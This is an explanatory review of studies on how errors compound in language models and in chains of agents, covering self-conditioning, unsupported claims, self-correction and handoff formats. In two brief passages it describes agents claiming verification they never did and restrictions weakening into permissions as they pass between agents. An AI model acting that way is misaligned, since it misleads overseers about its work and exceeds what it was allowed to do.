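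Asking the models to think step by step cut the average error rate to 9.4% for ChatGPT and 3.9% for GPT-4. When GPT-4 still made a mistake, it identified the false claim in 55 of 58 cases when shown it separately. Reasoning first prevented most of the early wrong answers, but a mistake within the reasoning could still lead to others.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) isolated the effect of a false premise more cleanly. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, processed a ledger one record at a time, writing a running count, a code, the sum of two numbers and a copied word for each record. Without interference, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised the count in one of the model's own lines by 10 at about step 100.

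Sixteen to 20 steps later, the model was still counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. It added 1 correctly each time, so the later errors all came from that one number. In another 20 runs, Serval put a reminder of the correct count before each later message, and the model returned to the right count within two steps every time.

Models don't always follow a false step to its conclusion. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly with written reasoning, introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. Another model, acting as judge, classified 27.8% of the continuations as carrying the error through to a wrong answer, 26.9% as correcting it, and 45.3% as reaching the right answer without mentioning it. A simpler, rule-based scoring method put the share of wrong answers at 43.0%, so these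 proportions depend heavily on the scoring.

### Self-conditioning in a running sum

Sinha and colleagues tested for self-conditioning with a task in which each new step was easy and could be scored separately from earlier mistakes. They gave models a dictionary that mapped five-letter words to numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or factual knowledge.

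The main experiment tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. The models had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns was also declining, so errors accumulating at a constant rate could not fully explain the failures.

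Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A new answer counted as correct if the model had added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. This scoring prevents a false premise from looking like self-conditioning, because one bad total doesn't make every later turn count as an error. (It would also penalise a model that went back and repaired the total, but a model answering without any reasoning is unlikely to redo a hundred additions.)

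Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history was entirely correct, which shows the effect of a longer input. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Input length stayed the same, so this further drop is the evidence for self-conditioning.

Size helped with only one of these problems. Three very large models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy still fell as the history contained more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the same ability that lets models learn a task from examples in the prompt also leads them to continue a pattern of mistakes.

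Reasoning made a much bigger difference. Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which reason at length before answering, were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Asking ordinary models to write out their reasoning didn't have this effect. The thinking models had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results instead of likely continuations. The software also removed their old reasoning from the history, and their new reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers. Any of these differences could explain the result, which comes from one family of models on one task.

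Showing models only their most recent turns worked better than telling them to check their earlier total before each new step. The checks helped Gemma models at first, but they used up the models' context and accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely benefited and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself. Keeping only recent turns suits a running sum, where the last total is all the model needs, but an agent that did this might forget what the user had asked for.

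It is less clear how often self-conditioning causes failures in realistic agents. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores). They did not test whether the agents would have succeeded with a corrected history. Some of the failures they counted, such as an agent misjudging its progress because of an earlier output, could equally be cases of an agent relying on a false premise.

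### Whether the effect extends to other tasks

Later studies support the general finding. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed attempts into the context of 11 models on eight reasoning tasks, and performance fell by 10 to 20%. The new errors tended to be similar in structure to the old ones. The effect persisted even when models were told that the earlier attempt had failed, or correctly recognized the failure themselves. Fine-tuning and cleaning up the context each restored only part of the lost performance.

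*Pigeonholing* (2026) compared models' accuracy on individual problems with and without an earlier wrong answer in the conversation. If the wrong answer had little effect, a model would usually solve the same problems in both conditions. For GPT-4.1, accuracy in the two conditions was almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.13, where 1 would mean that the ranking of the problems hadn't changed. The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the wrong answer seems to have affected those models less, though the correlations don't measure how far accuracy fell.

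A model's earlier answer can influence its answer to a different question. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) placed a "yes" or "no" in a model's previous turn and found that this shifted the probability of "yes" on a second question, even though the conversation contained no request for consistency. In smaller models, ten attention heads (components that carry information from earlier text to later text) accounted for the whole effect. In models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, the ten most important heads accounted for only 28% to 40% of it, so switching off a few heads is unlikely to remove the effect in these larger models.

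Serval's ledger suggests that earlier mistakes have a limited effect, since a history full of wrong counts apparently didn't make the model much worse at everything else. In another experiment, Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, which made the count go wrong in all 20 runs. On one of the two computers used, 5,072 of 8,000 lines had a wrong count, but the model got the codes and sums on those lines wrong only 0.58% of the time, compared with 0.77% without the irrelevant text. However, Serval designed the experiment to study the inserted text, and the results from the other computer are consistent with an increase of up to 62% in code and sum errors.

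Together with Cheng and colleagues' finding about structure, this suggests that models are more likely to repeat the kind of mistake they have already made than to make more mistakes of every kind. An agent that has misread several invoices may well misread another, but there is less reason to expect it to start miscounting them.

### Unsupported claims in long answers

Chakrabarti (2026) studied long factual answers, such as biographies, and argued that mistakes compound faster in bigger models. The paper, *Reliability Scales Inversely*, is a single-author preprint from July 2026. It compares each model with a larger one from the same family, which Chakrabarti calls an oracle, although the larger model can also be wrong.

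When a model writes, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Let *p_M* be the model's probability for a token and *p_O* the larger model's. Their disagreement about that token is

*δ* = log *p_M* − log *p_O*

Averaged over the tokens the model might pick, the square of this disagreement has two parts:

average of *δ*² = (average of *δ*)² + variance of *δ*

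Chakrabarti calls the average of *δ* the bias and its variance the decoding risk. Suppose a smaller model gives the right word a probability of 90% and a wrong one 10%, while the larger model gives them 99% and 1%. The squared bias is only 0.02, but the risk is 0.52. The two models agree well on average, but one time in ten the smaller one will write a word to which the larger one gives a probability of only 1%, and that word then stays in the context and affects everything after it.

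As model size increased from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, both parts of the squared disagreement shrank, but the risk shrank more slowly, so its share rose from 31% to 49%. On this account, a larger model has learned more but still occasionally commits to an avoidable bad choice.

Chakrabarti then measured whether one unsupported claim made the next more likely. A Claude model with web search checked each claim in the answers. The table covers only answers with both supported and unsupported claims, so that topics a model had no information about would not dominate the results.

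| Model | Next claim unsupported, after a supported claim | Next claim unsupported, after an unsupported claim | Difference | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 6 points | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 20 points | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 21 points | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 21 points | 1.71 |

The relative risk, which is the second percentage divided by the first, rose with every increase in model size, but the difference between the percentages barely changed after the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Larger models made fewer mistakes after both supported and unsupported claims. The relative risk kept rising because the nearly constant difference was larger in proportion to the falling percentage of mistakes after supported claims.

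Chakrabarti's measure of decline within an answer has the same problem. On one set of questions, the rate of unsupported claims rose by 49% between the start and end of an answer for Qwen3-1.7B, and by 153% for Qwen3-32B. The smaller model's rate rose from 38.3% to about 57%, while the larger model's rose from 11.1% to about 28%, still below the smaller model's starting rate. In percentage points, the larger model's increase was slightly smaller.

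The share of supported claims mostly rose with model size. On the same questions, it rose steadily from 37.1% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 75.2% for the largest. On two other question sets, it rose up to 14 billion parameters, then fell at 32 billion, from 67.2% to 65.1% on one and from 42.3% to 37.1% on the other. Despite the paper's title, the larger model is therefore still generally the better choice for accurate answers.

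The pattern in consecutive claims also doesn't prove that one error caused the next. A model may have plenty of information about a scientist's career but little about her childhood, and several claims about her childhood would then be wrong for the same reason. Later claims may also depend on earlier false ones as premises. Excluding answers that were entirely right or entirely wrong reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

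Chakrabarti's intervention gives stronger evidence that decoding risk matters. After a model made an unsupported claim, software compared the model's probabilities with the larger model's at each step. When they differed greatly, it adjusted the probabilities to reduce the variance of *δ* without changing its average. With the best setting for each of six models, this cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. Applying the adjustment only between an unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors.

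Chakrabarti acknowledges that the intervention was a test of the mechanism and not a usable remedy. Anyone who could run the larger model at every step could let it write the answer instead. The intervention also steered the model away from words to which the larger model assigned low probability, which would reduce errors even if the first mistake had no effect on later ones. A direct test of self-conditioning would correct the first unsupported claim and then let the model continue without help.

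### Whether a model can tell that it has gone wrong

A model's own uncertainty does not reliably reveal its mistakes, which makes the model harder to correct. Chakrabarti found that uncertainty over the next token rose sharply at the first unsupported claim, but that the increase halved in less than one token. Disagreement with the larger model lasted several tokens longer, so the model's uncertainty soon fell while it was still continuing from a bad choice.

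Semantic entropy is a common way to detect false claims. It measures how much the meanings of several answers from a model vary, on the theory that a model is less consistent when it is guessing. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a series, even though the later ones were nearly four times as common. A detector with a fixed threshold would therefore miss more of the later claims.

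Chakrabarti presents this as partly a mathematical necessity, because decoding risk depends on the larger model's probabilities and the smaller model can't calculate it from its own. But the smaller model's uncertainty could still help predict that risk. The comparison also covered only unsupported claims, so semantic entropy could still distinguish them from supported claims if it was even lower for the supported ones.

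Other evidence suggests that a model's consistency and confidence are unreliable guides. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, asked three models about passages that used familiar words in a special sense, as contracts often do. Without the definition, models often repeated the same wrong answer, and neither this consistency nor their stated confidence reliably revealed the error. Supplying the source's definition fixed most of the errors on artificial questions and about half of those on real contracts. A definition drawn from the model's own knowledge did not fix them.

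### A two-state illustration

Suppose each claim depends only on whether the previous one was supported. With the figures for Qwen3-8B, the probability that a claim is unsupported is then 0.29 after a supported claim and 0.50 after an unsupported one. This simplified case illustrates how much a link between consecutive errors could matter, but real answers depend on much more than the previous claim.

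Let *u* be the long-run share of unsupported claims. It must stay the same from one claim to the next, so

*u* = 0.29 × (1 − *u*) + 0.50 × *u*

which gives

*u* = 0.29 / (0.29 + 0.50) ≈ 0.37

If the rate of unsupported claims were 0.29 regardless of the previous claim, an answer with 100 claims would contain 29 unsupported ones on average. With the dependence on the previous claim, it would contain about 37, which is amplification because the rate increases as well as the total.

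The increase is limited, however, because each supported claim partly resets the process. After a supported claim, the next claim has a 29% chance of being unsupported. That chance rises to 35% for the second claim and 36% for the third, then levels off just under 37%. Unsupported claims also come in longer runs, averaging 2 in a row instead of 1.4.

The same calculation gives long-run rates of 79%, 60% and 49% for the three smaller models, so the largest of the four still has the lowest rate despite its higher relative risk. Because the rate settles after about three claims, this link can't explain a decline that continues throughout a long answer. That decline might come from the growing length of the text, the combined influence of many earlier errors, or a tendency to state the best-known facts first.

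All of this assumes that the first error causes the second. If the pattern exists only because some parts of a topic are harder than others, correcting an early mistake would not reduce later ones.

### When models correct themselves

Models sometimes notice and fix their mistakes, as they did in 26.9% of the continuations with an altered reasoning step. In those cases, the context still included the question and the reasoning before the altered step, so the models had the information they needed to find the error.

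According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, asking a model to correct its finished answer without outside information doesn't reliably improve its reasoning and can make it worse. The survey also discusses the "Error Depth Hypothesis", which holds that stronger models make fewer mistakes, but that the remaining ones are deeper and harder for the model to find. If this is right, models could become worse at correcting their own mistakes as they improve.

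In *The Mirror Loop*, a small study, DeVilling (2025) had three inexpensive models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) revise their answers ten times. The amount of text they changed fell by 55% between the early and late rounds, and their accuracy on arithmetic and coding problems stayed the same or declined slightly. A single outside check in the third round led them to make larger changes again, though these were not necessarily improvements.

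Training can help a model correct its mistakes if the errors it trains on resemble its own. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial errors into correct reasoning and trained models to recognise and fix them. The models improved little, even on simple tasks, and often repeated a mistake just after catching it. The artificial errors differed too much from the models' own. This may help explain why reinforcement learning, which lets a model practise on its own mistakes, has worked better.

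Whether a model needs outside help to correct a mistake depends on what information would expose it. *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of six-turn conversations about images, introduces a false statement at the third turn. The models' accuracy fell sharply in the middle turns, then recovered considerably in the last, when they were prompted to look closely at the image again. The questions also changed from turn to turn, which may account for part of the recovery. But the image had been available throughout, so the models seem to have needed only a prompt to re-examine it.

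Rereading can't help when the evidence is somewhere else, such as in the billing database in the refund example or on a missing page that defines a contract's terms. At best, the model can then work out what to look up.

### When the mistake has already had an effect

Removing old mistakes from an agent's history doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or changing a database. Sinha and colleagues' results might suggest that developers should remove these mistakes, which would be safe in their task because the running total existed only in the conversation.

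*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of earlier mistakes on a benchmark where agents fill in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan. The researchers stopped agents that had already saved a wrong entry, and two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, took over from 319 such points. The researchers left the wrong entry in the grid and varied only the agent's history.

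| History given to the new model | Share of the next few open entries completed correctly |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| Rewritten to say that the agent had saved the correct entry | 44% |
| Unedited, plus a message with no useful information | 51% |
| Unedited, plus a message identifying the mistake and the correct entry | 66% |

Both the rewritten history and the truthful message contained the correct entry, but only the message indicated that the model still had work to do. Models did worse with the rewritten history than with the mistake left visible. In most cases the wrong entry was one the researchers scored, so part of the drop probably came from models not fixing it because the history showed it as already correct.

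This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of honesty in the history, because the messages also differed in source and position. The truthful message came from the user, while the rewritten entry appeared elsewhere as the agent's own action. Most runs also reached their 24-step limit (80% with the rewritten history and 60% with the truthful message), so some models might have recovered with more steps.

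A second experiment varied the real outcome as well as the reported one. After an agent changed a database, the researchers either kept the change or reversed it, and recorded either success or failure in the agent's history. Models completed more tasks when the report was true. When the change was missing, they completed 45% of tasks after a true report of failure and 28% after a false report of success. When the change was present, they completed 49% after a true report of success and 38% after a false report of failure.

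If the refund agent has already paid the wrong customer, deleting the mistaken note about the enterprise plan would leave the next agent with no reason to question the payment. A new note should state that the customer was not on the enterprise plan, that the refund has gone out, and that nobody has recovered the money.

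## What happens to a claim passed along a line of agents

In the refund example, a claim about the enterprise plan went from a support thread to a note, then to a summary, and then to a payment. Each agent that rewrites a claim can distort it or correct it. Results from studies of such chains differ on which happens more often, partly because the studies measure different things.

### Four measures of change

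A claim survives if the last agent's text still contains it. Its meaning changes if the last version asserts something different from the original. An agent adds unsupported detail when it writes something with no basis in the text it received or in any other evidence. Amplification is an increase in the rate, number or reach of errors from the start of the chain to the end.

Suppose an agent writes, "The customer is on the enterprise plan." The customer is actually on the basic plan, which is also paid, and joined in March. No agent has looked up the customer's plan or join date.

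| What the last agent writes | Original claim survives | Meaning changes | Unsupported detail | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The customer has the enterprise plan." | Yes | No | No | No |
| "The customer has a paid plan." | No | Yes | No | No |
| "The customer, who joined in March, is on the enterprise plan." | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The original sentence, in three different customer records | Yes | No | No | Yes |

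The sentence about a paid plan is true, so the change of meaning happened to remove the error. The joining date is also true, so the agent added an unsupported detail but not an error. Copying the original sentence into three records spreads the error without changing a word. An agent can also amplify an error by deleting the original claim but keeping three false conclusions it drew from it.

### How rewriting changes a claim

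Early studies had language models play the telephone game, in which each player passes on a message from the one before. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) tracked how positive, toxic, difficult and long the texts were, and found that these properties tended to drift towards certain values. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models repeatedly translated a text into other languages and back, and adding languages or models to the chain often increased the distortion.

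Rewriting can also make a claim sound more certain without adding any facts. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and had another model judge which version sounded more certain. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to increase the certainty as to reduce it. When a Claude 4.5 model paraphrased the radiology sentences, 20% sounded more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With the scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first rewrite. People often disagreed about which version sounded more certain, but the judging model matched the human consensus better than the average person did.

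*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes several ways restrictions can weaken as they pass between agents. An agent that shortens a message may turn an order to stop into a caveat, or treat past approval of a similar case as permission for the current one. Firmer claims and weaker restrictions both make the next agent more likely to act.

An error can also take a new form. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a line of four agents that wrote reports on company accounts. A researcher extracted figures from financial filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned the results into prose, and a reviewer checked the prose for consistency. After the researcher finished, Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures, mostly by 15% to 40%. Each later agent saw only the text from the agent before it.

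In the paper's example, the researcher reports a cost of $71.2 billion instead of the true $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from the wrong figure, and the writer blames the increase on supply-chain problems. This is amplification, because one false number leads to a false growth rate and an invented explanation.

Without the filings, GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the altered figures in the researcher's text but only 50.9% in the reviewer's. Singh and Pawar conclude that rewriting makes errors harder to recognise. But detection also fell, from 91.9% to 67.1%, for a simple program that compared the numbers with the correct ones, which confident prose can't affect. Both rates cover all 346 figures, so some of the decline probably reflects figures that had been dropped from the text or changed to other numbers.

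In a separate run with another model and no checks, 60.7% of the altered figures reached the final report. That rate may understate how often errors persisted, because it seems to count only the altered figures themselves. A report that omitted the $71.2 billion but kept the 8.3% increase would then count as free of the error.

### When later agents improve an answer

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that unreliable claims became less common along the chain. The researchers ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original prompt and everything the earlier agents had written, then produced a new answer. In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy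 also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769.

To calculate the score, software splits an answer into individual factual claims. It compares each claim with a list of verified facts and measures the claim's similarity *s* to the closest one. It also calculates a penalty *ψ* for resemblance to common kinds of error. A claim's rule-based score is

*r* = [(1 − *s*) + *λψ*] / (1 + *λ*)

where *λ* controls the weight of the penalty. A language model separately estimates the probability *q* that the claim is unsupported or false. The answer's score combines the averages of *r* and *q* over all its claims:

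hallucination score = *w* × (average *r*) + (1 − *w*) × (average *q*)

The weight *w* is higher when the claims closely and consistently match the verified facts. The penalty never reaches zero, so even a true claim adds to the score. A score of 0.272 therefore doesn't mean that 27.2% of the claims were false. A true detail missing from the list of verified facts can also score badly.

The score and the accuracy can fall together. Suppose an answer contains eight true claims that score 0.3 each and two false claims that score 0.9 each. The average score is 0.42 and the accuracy is 80%. The next agent deletes one true claim and rewords the other seven to resemble the verified facts more closely, which lowers their scores to 0.2. It also makes the two false claims vaguer, which lowers their scores to 0.5, but they are still false. The average score has now fallen to 0.27 and the accuracy to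 78%.

Jamshidi and colleagues also matched claims between consecutive answers. They classified 35.2% as corrected, 19.4% as weakened, 21.3% as preserved errors and 7.3% as worse than before. A further 11.4% had disappeared, and 3.8% had been true until the next agent distorted or removed them. Much of the improvement therefore seems real, but some of it came from agents dropping claims.

Llama 3 70B's average score over all its answers matches the third agent's average to six decimal places. The published averages for the other models fit the same pattern, with GPT-5.3 always first and DeepSeek-V3 second. The decline from 0.422 to 0.272 therefore can't be attributed to position alone, because the first and last agents were also different models.

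A further test of all six possible orders helps separate the two. Chains that ended with Llama had final scores of 0.263 and 0.271, while those that ended with GPT-5.3 had 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.09 lower in last place than in first, a little over half of the original decline. Its accuracy barely changed, from 0.789 in first place to 0.789 or 0.791 in last, so the loss of accuracy in the main experiment may have come from ending with Llama. Later agents seem to reduce the score, but by less than the main result suggests.

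Adding agents doesn't clearly make the answer more accurate. A single agent had an accuracy of 0.792, slightly above the 0.769 for three agents. With retrieved documents, a single agent reached 0.815 in one of the paper's tables and 0.798 in another, which suggests that outside evidence was more useful for accuracy than two more rounds of rewriting.

### When later agents add detail

The results were very different when agents saw only the previous agent's text. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) passed claims through five agents, each starting with a fresh context. The claims came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and were all labeled "not enough info" because the available Wikipedia evidence neither supported nor contradicted them. The agents used five small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

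Cao and Dou told every agent to write "a concise verified summary" for the next one, but gave the agents nothing to verify the claim with. One set of chains used the same model in all five positions, and another always used Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Granite, in that order. Each claim went through each chain three times.

A separate language model checked whether each output implied the original claim and whether the claim implied the output. If both were true, the output had kept the claim's meaning. If only the output implied the claim, the agent had added information. If only the claim implied the output, the agent had kept just part of the claim. The remaining outputs either contradicted the claim or had lost it.

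Cao and Dou also split each output into small factual units and calculated the share that was unsupported:

unsupported detail = units that neither the original claim nor the evidence supports / all units

If the original claim was that a film came out in 2002, and an agent repeated this and added that the film won three awards, the result would be 1/2. The table shows the results along the chains. Figures for chains that use one model throughout are averages over the five models, and the names in brackets apply only to the mixed chain.

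| Agent | One model: same meaning | One model: unsupported detail | Mixed: same meaning | Mixed: unsupported detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Qwen) | 74.73% | 0.207 | 93.53% | 0.060 |
| 2 (Gemma) | 68.91% | 0.258 | 90.33% | 0.071 |
| 3 (Llama) | 65.84% | 0.285 | 79.27% | 0.148 |
| 4 (Mistral) | 63.99% | 0.301 | 41.60% | 0.466 |
| 5 (Granite) | 62.67% | 0.311 | 31.33% | 0.590 |

When every agent used the same model, two-thirds of the final amount was present after the first agent. Each later agent added less than the one before (0.051, 0.027, 0.016 and 0.010), so a much longer chain might not be much worse. This pattern doesn't suggest that self-conditioning made the models steadily less reliable.

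In the mixed chain, 60% of the increase between the first agent and the last came at Mistral's position. That could be because Mistral adds a lot of detail, because the text had already changed before Mistral received it, or both. Cao and Dou tested only one order, so they can't separate these explanations. They also can't conclude that mixing models is itself harmful, because the mixed chain starts with Qwen, which added little, while the single-model figures average Qwen with four other models that apparently added about four times as much in the first position.

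The measure of unsupported detail also counts contradictions as well as additions, because the original claim doesn't imply either. In the mixed chain, 28.93% of the final outputs had added information, 20.67% contradicted the original claim and 12.33% had lost it. These sum to about 62%, close to the score of 0.590. With one model throughout, the same three categories sum to about 33%, and the score was 0.311. Much of the higher score in the mixed chain therefore reflects agents that replaced or denied the claim instead of adding to it.

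Some of the new material may also have been true. A model would raise the score by adding a film's correct release date from memory or by correctly denying a false claim. Cao and Dou say that their measures track changes from the original and don't show which version is true. The experiment therefore shows that unsupported material increased, which would count as amplification only if enough of it was false.

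### Adding a provenance record

Cao and Dou then repeated the experiment with a provenance record for each claim. Every agent received the claim with its support status, source, evidence and transmission history, and returned all of these in a structured format. The table shows the results after five agents.

| Final output | One model, text only | One model, with record | Mixed, text only | Mixed, with record |
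|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Original plus added information | 14.67% | 0.49% | 28.93% | 0.67% |
| Only part of the original | 3.87% | 0.04% | 6.73% | 0.13% |
| Contradicts the original | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Original lost | 7.43% | 0.95% | 12.33% | 1.40% |
| Unsupported detail | 0.311 | 0.021 | 0.590 | 0.029 |

The improvement is very large, and it doesn't depend on using a single model. But the record changed the agents' task as well as the information they had. Agents given only text had to write a summary. Those given the record had to fill in a form with a field for the claim itself, and the easiest way to complete it was to copy the claim.

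The agents in the mixed chain appear to have mostly copied the text they received. For the first three agents, every output kept the original meaning, and both unsupported detail and the measured distance in meaning rounded to 0.000. Small changes appeared at Mistral's position, where 95.80% of outputs kept the original meaning. The share was 95.73% after Granite, which suggests Granite mostly copied Mistral's output, including its changes.

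The agents usually copied the rest of the record too. With one model throughout, 84% to 94% of outputs at each position returned every field correctly. In the mixed chain, Mistral did so in only 64.60% of cases, but Granite, the next agent, did so in 99.93%. Cao and Dou checked each agent against the fields it had received, so an accurate copy of an already damaged record counted as correct.

Cao and Dou leave testing the parts of the record separately to future work. A useful comparison would give some agents the structured form with only the claim in it, and others a plain instruction to copy the claim word for word. If those agents did as well as agents given the full record, the support status and history would have contributed little. A third group could receive the full record but have to combine several claims in a paragraph, since an agent that must combine or shorten information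 can't simply copy it. *Facts Without Rules* (2026), which studies handoffs that keep facts but lose the rules attached to them, uses this kind of design to compare plain summaries, short summaries, an instruction to preserve the markers, a fixed template and a structured record.

If the only aim is to keep a claim unchanged, software can copy it from one end of the chain to the other without a language model. This would add no unsupported detail and use almost no compute.

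Passing a claim along intact does not add support for it. With text only, about 77% of the final outputs in the single-model chains and 60% in the mixed chain still contained the original claim, with or without additions. With the record, these figures rose to 97% and 96%, so the record helped more unsupported claims survive. That can be an improvement if the reader sees the support status and checks the claim, but Cao and Dou did not test whether any reader did.

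Labels may not be enough, since Claude Opus 5 often repeated claims labeled "unchecked" in earlier results. Hedges inside the claim worked better than labels in Kwon's tests, so a record could store "The customer may be on the enterprise plan, according to an unfinished support thread." An agent that copied that sentence would also copy the doubt. But a model has to write the hedge, and when Kwon told the model that writes memories to preserve hedges, it still turned some tentative remarks into firm statements.

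### Why the two studies point in opposite directions

Jamshidi and colleagues found that later agents made answers less suspect, while Cao and Dou found that later agents added unsupported material. The studies differ in so many ways that both findings can easily be right.

In Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, the last agent could compare all the earlier answers and reread the original prompt. Cao and Dou's agents saw only the latest version, so they couldn't tell whether an earlier agent had changed a claim. Singh and Pawar's agents also saw only the latest version, and most of the false figures survived.

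Jamshidi and colleagues also used models and topics that made correction easier. Their models were much larger, and their questions covered subjects those models handle well, such as DNA and vaccines. Cao and Dou deliberately chose claims that the available evidence couldn't settle and gave them to small models. A stronger model might have left more of those claims alone, but it would have had no evidence to correct them with.

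Cao and Dou's instructions may have caused the claim to change more. An agent that must write a "verified" summary without any evidence can repeat the claim, say that it can't verify it, or act as though it had checked. After one agent, 10% of the single-model outputs already contradicted the original, so some models may have tried to judge the claim from memory. The claim might have changed much less if the agents had been told to pass it on without adding or checking anything.

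The same outputs could look better in one study and worse in the other. Suppose one agent writes that the Western Roman Empire fell in 467, and a later agent corrects the year to 476. Jamshidi and colleagues compare each answer with verified facts, so the correction would probably improve the score. Cao and Dou compare each version with the original claim, so they would count it as a contradiction and as unsupported detail.

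The available results suggest that a chain is more likely to improve an answer when its agents know the subject and can see the original material. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so the results don't show how much each contributes. Researchers could easily measure the effect of access to the original by giving Cao and Dou's agents the original claim at every step and keeping the models and instructions the same.

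### Passing the original material instead of a summary

Anthropic's engineers advise having sub-agents pass along references to stored files, and consider this especially useful for structured output such as code, reports and charts. They expect it to prevent information loss and avoid the overhead of copying long outputs, but they report no measurement of either benefit. Their best-known figure, a 90.2% improvement on an internal test, compares a multi-agent system with a single agent, so it does not measure the effect of passing file references instead of summaries.

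KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, made a closer comparison using interrupted programming tasks. They stopped a Qwen agent at 181 points in its work and had another agent finish the job. The new agent always received the program's current files. In one condition it received only those files. In the other three it also received the full log of the earlier agent's work, a free-form summary of the log, or a note with fixed fields. The table shows how often the new agent solved the task in each condition.

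| Model taking over | Files only | Files and full log | Files and summary | Files and structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4% | 52.5% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemma | 42.5% | 49.2% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| Devstral | 34.3% | 49.2% | 43.6% | 44.8% |

All three models did best with the full log, but by only 1.1 to 5.6 percentage points over a summary. KC and Budathoki compared each format only with the files alone when testing for significance, so chance might explain the difference between the log and the summary. The log also saved more effort than a summary, with a Devstral agent taking a median of 73 steps instead of 123.

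*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) proposes a way to express such a loss. It takes the negative logarithm of the success rate with a summary and with the full material, and calls the difference the handoff tax. If a longer context did no harm of its own, the tax would be

*h* = ln(success rate with full material / success rate with summary)

With KC and Budathoki's figures, *h* is 0.02 for Qwen, 0.11 for Gemma and 0.12 for Devstral. The paper also adjusts for models' tendency to fail more often as their context grows. That adjustment could matter here because a full log can be harder to use than a summary, even when it contains everything an agent needs. The median starting prompt was about 87,000 characters with the log and 9,800 with a summary.

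KC and Budathoki studied only one handoff. In a longer chain, each summary may depend on the previous one, and the loss can grow. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured this with 56 small text-based worlds whose hidden rules an agent had to discover. Each attempt earned a score from 0 to 5. Either one agent made eight attempts and remembered everything, or eight agents made one attempt each and left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. That was enough space to state all the rules of each world. The designer wrote such notes, and every model that received them scored at least 4.61.

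Liu then varied what the writer of each note could read and what the next agent received. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's average score over the last four attempts on the ten worlds where the chain lost most.

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Each agent gets a note based on the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| Each agent gets a note of the same length, based on the record of all attempts | 3.47 |
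| Each agent gets the full record | 4.29 |
| One agent makes all the attempts | 4.24 |

Changing agents caused no measurable loss when the next agent had the full record. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous note. Letting the writer read the full record recovered 70% of the loss, and 82% for GPT-6 Astra.

These percentages may be somewhat too high, because Liu chose the worlds with the largest losses and some of those losses were probably bad luck. Across all 56 worlds, writing from the record raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 3.77 to 4.16, compared with 4.41 for a single agent. That closes about 61% of the gap without making the notes longer.

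The notes failed mainly by leaving facts out. By the fifth attempt, GPT-6.1 Sol's ordinary notes correctly stated about half of the facts about a world, while only about 6% of the facts in its late notes were wrong. Errors that entered the chain still often persisted. From one note to the next, writers kept 89% of correct facts and 60% of wrong ones, and they corrected only 16% of the wrong ones.

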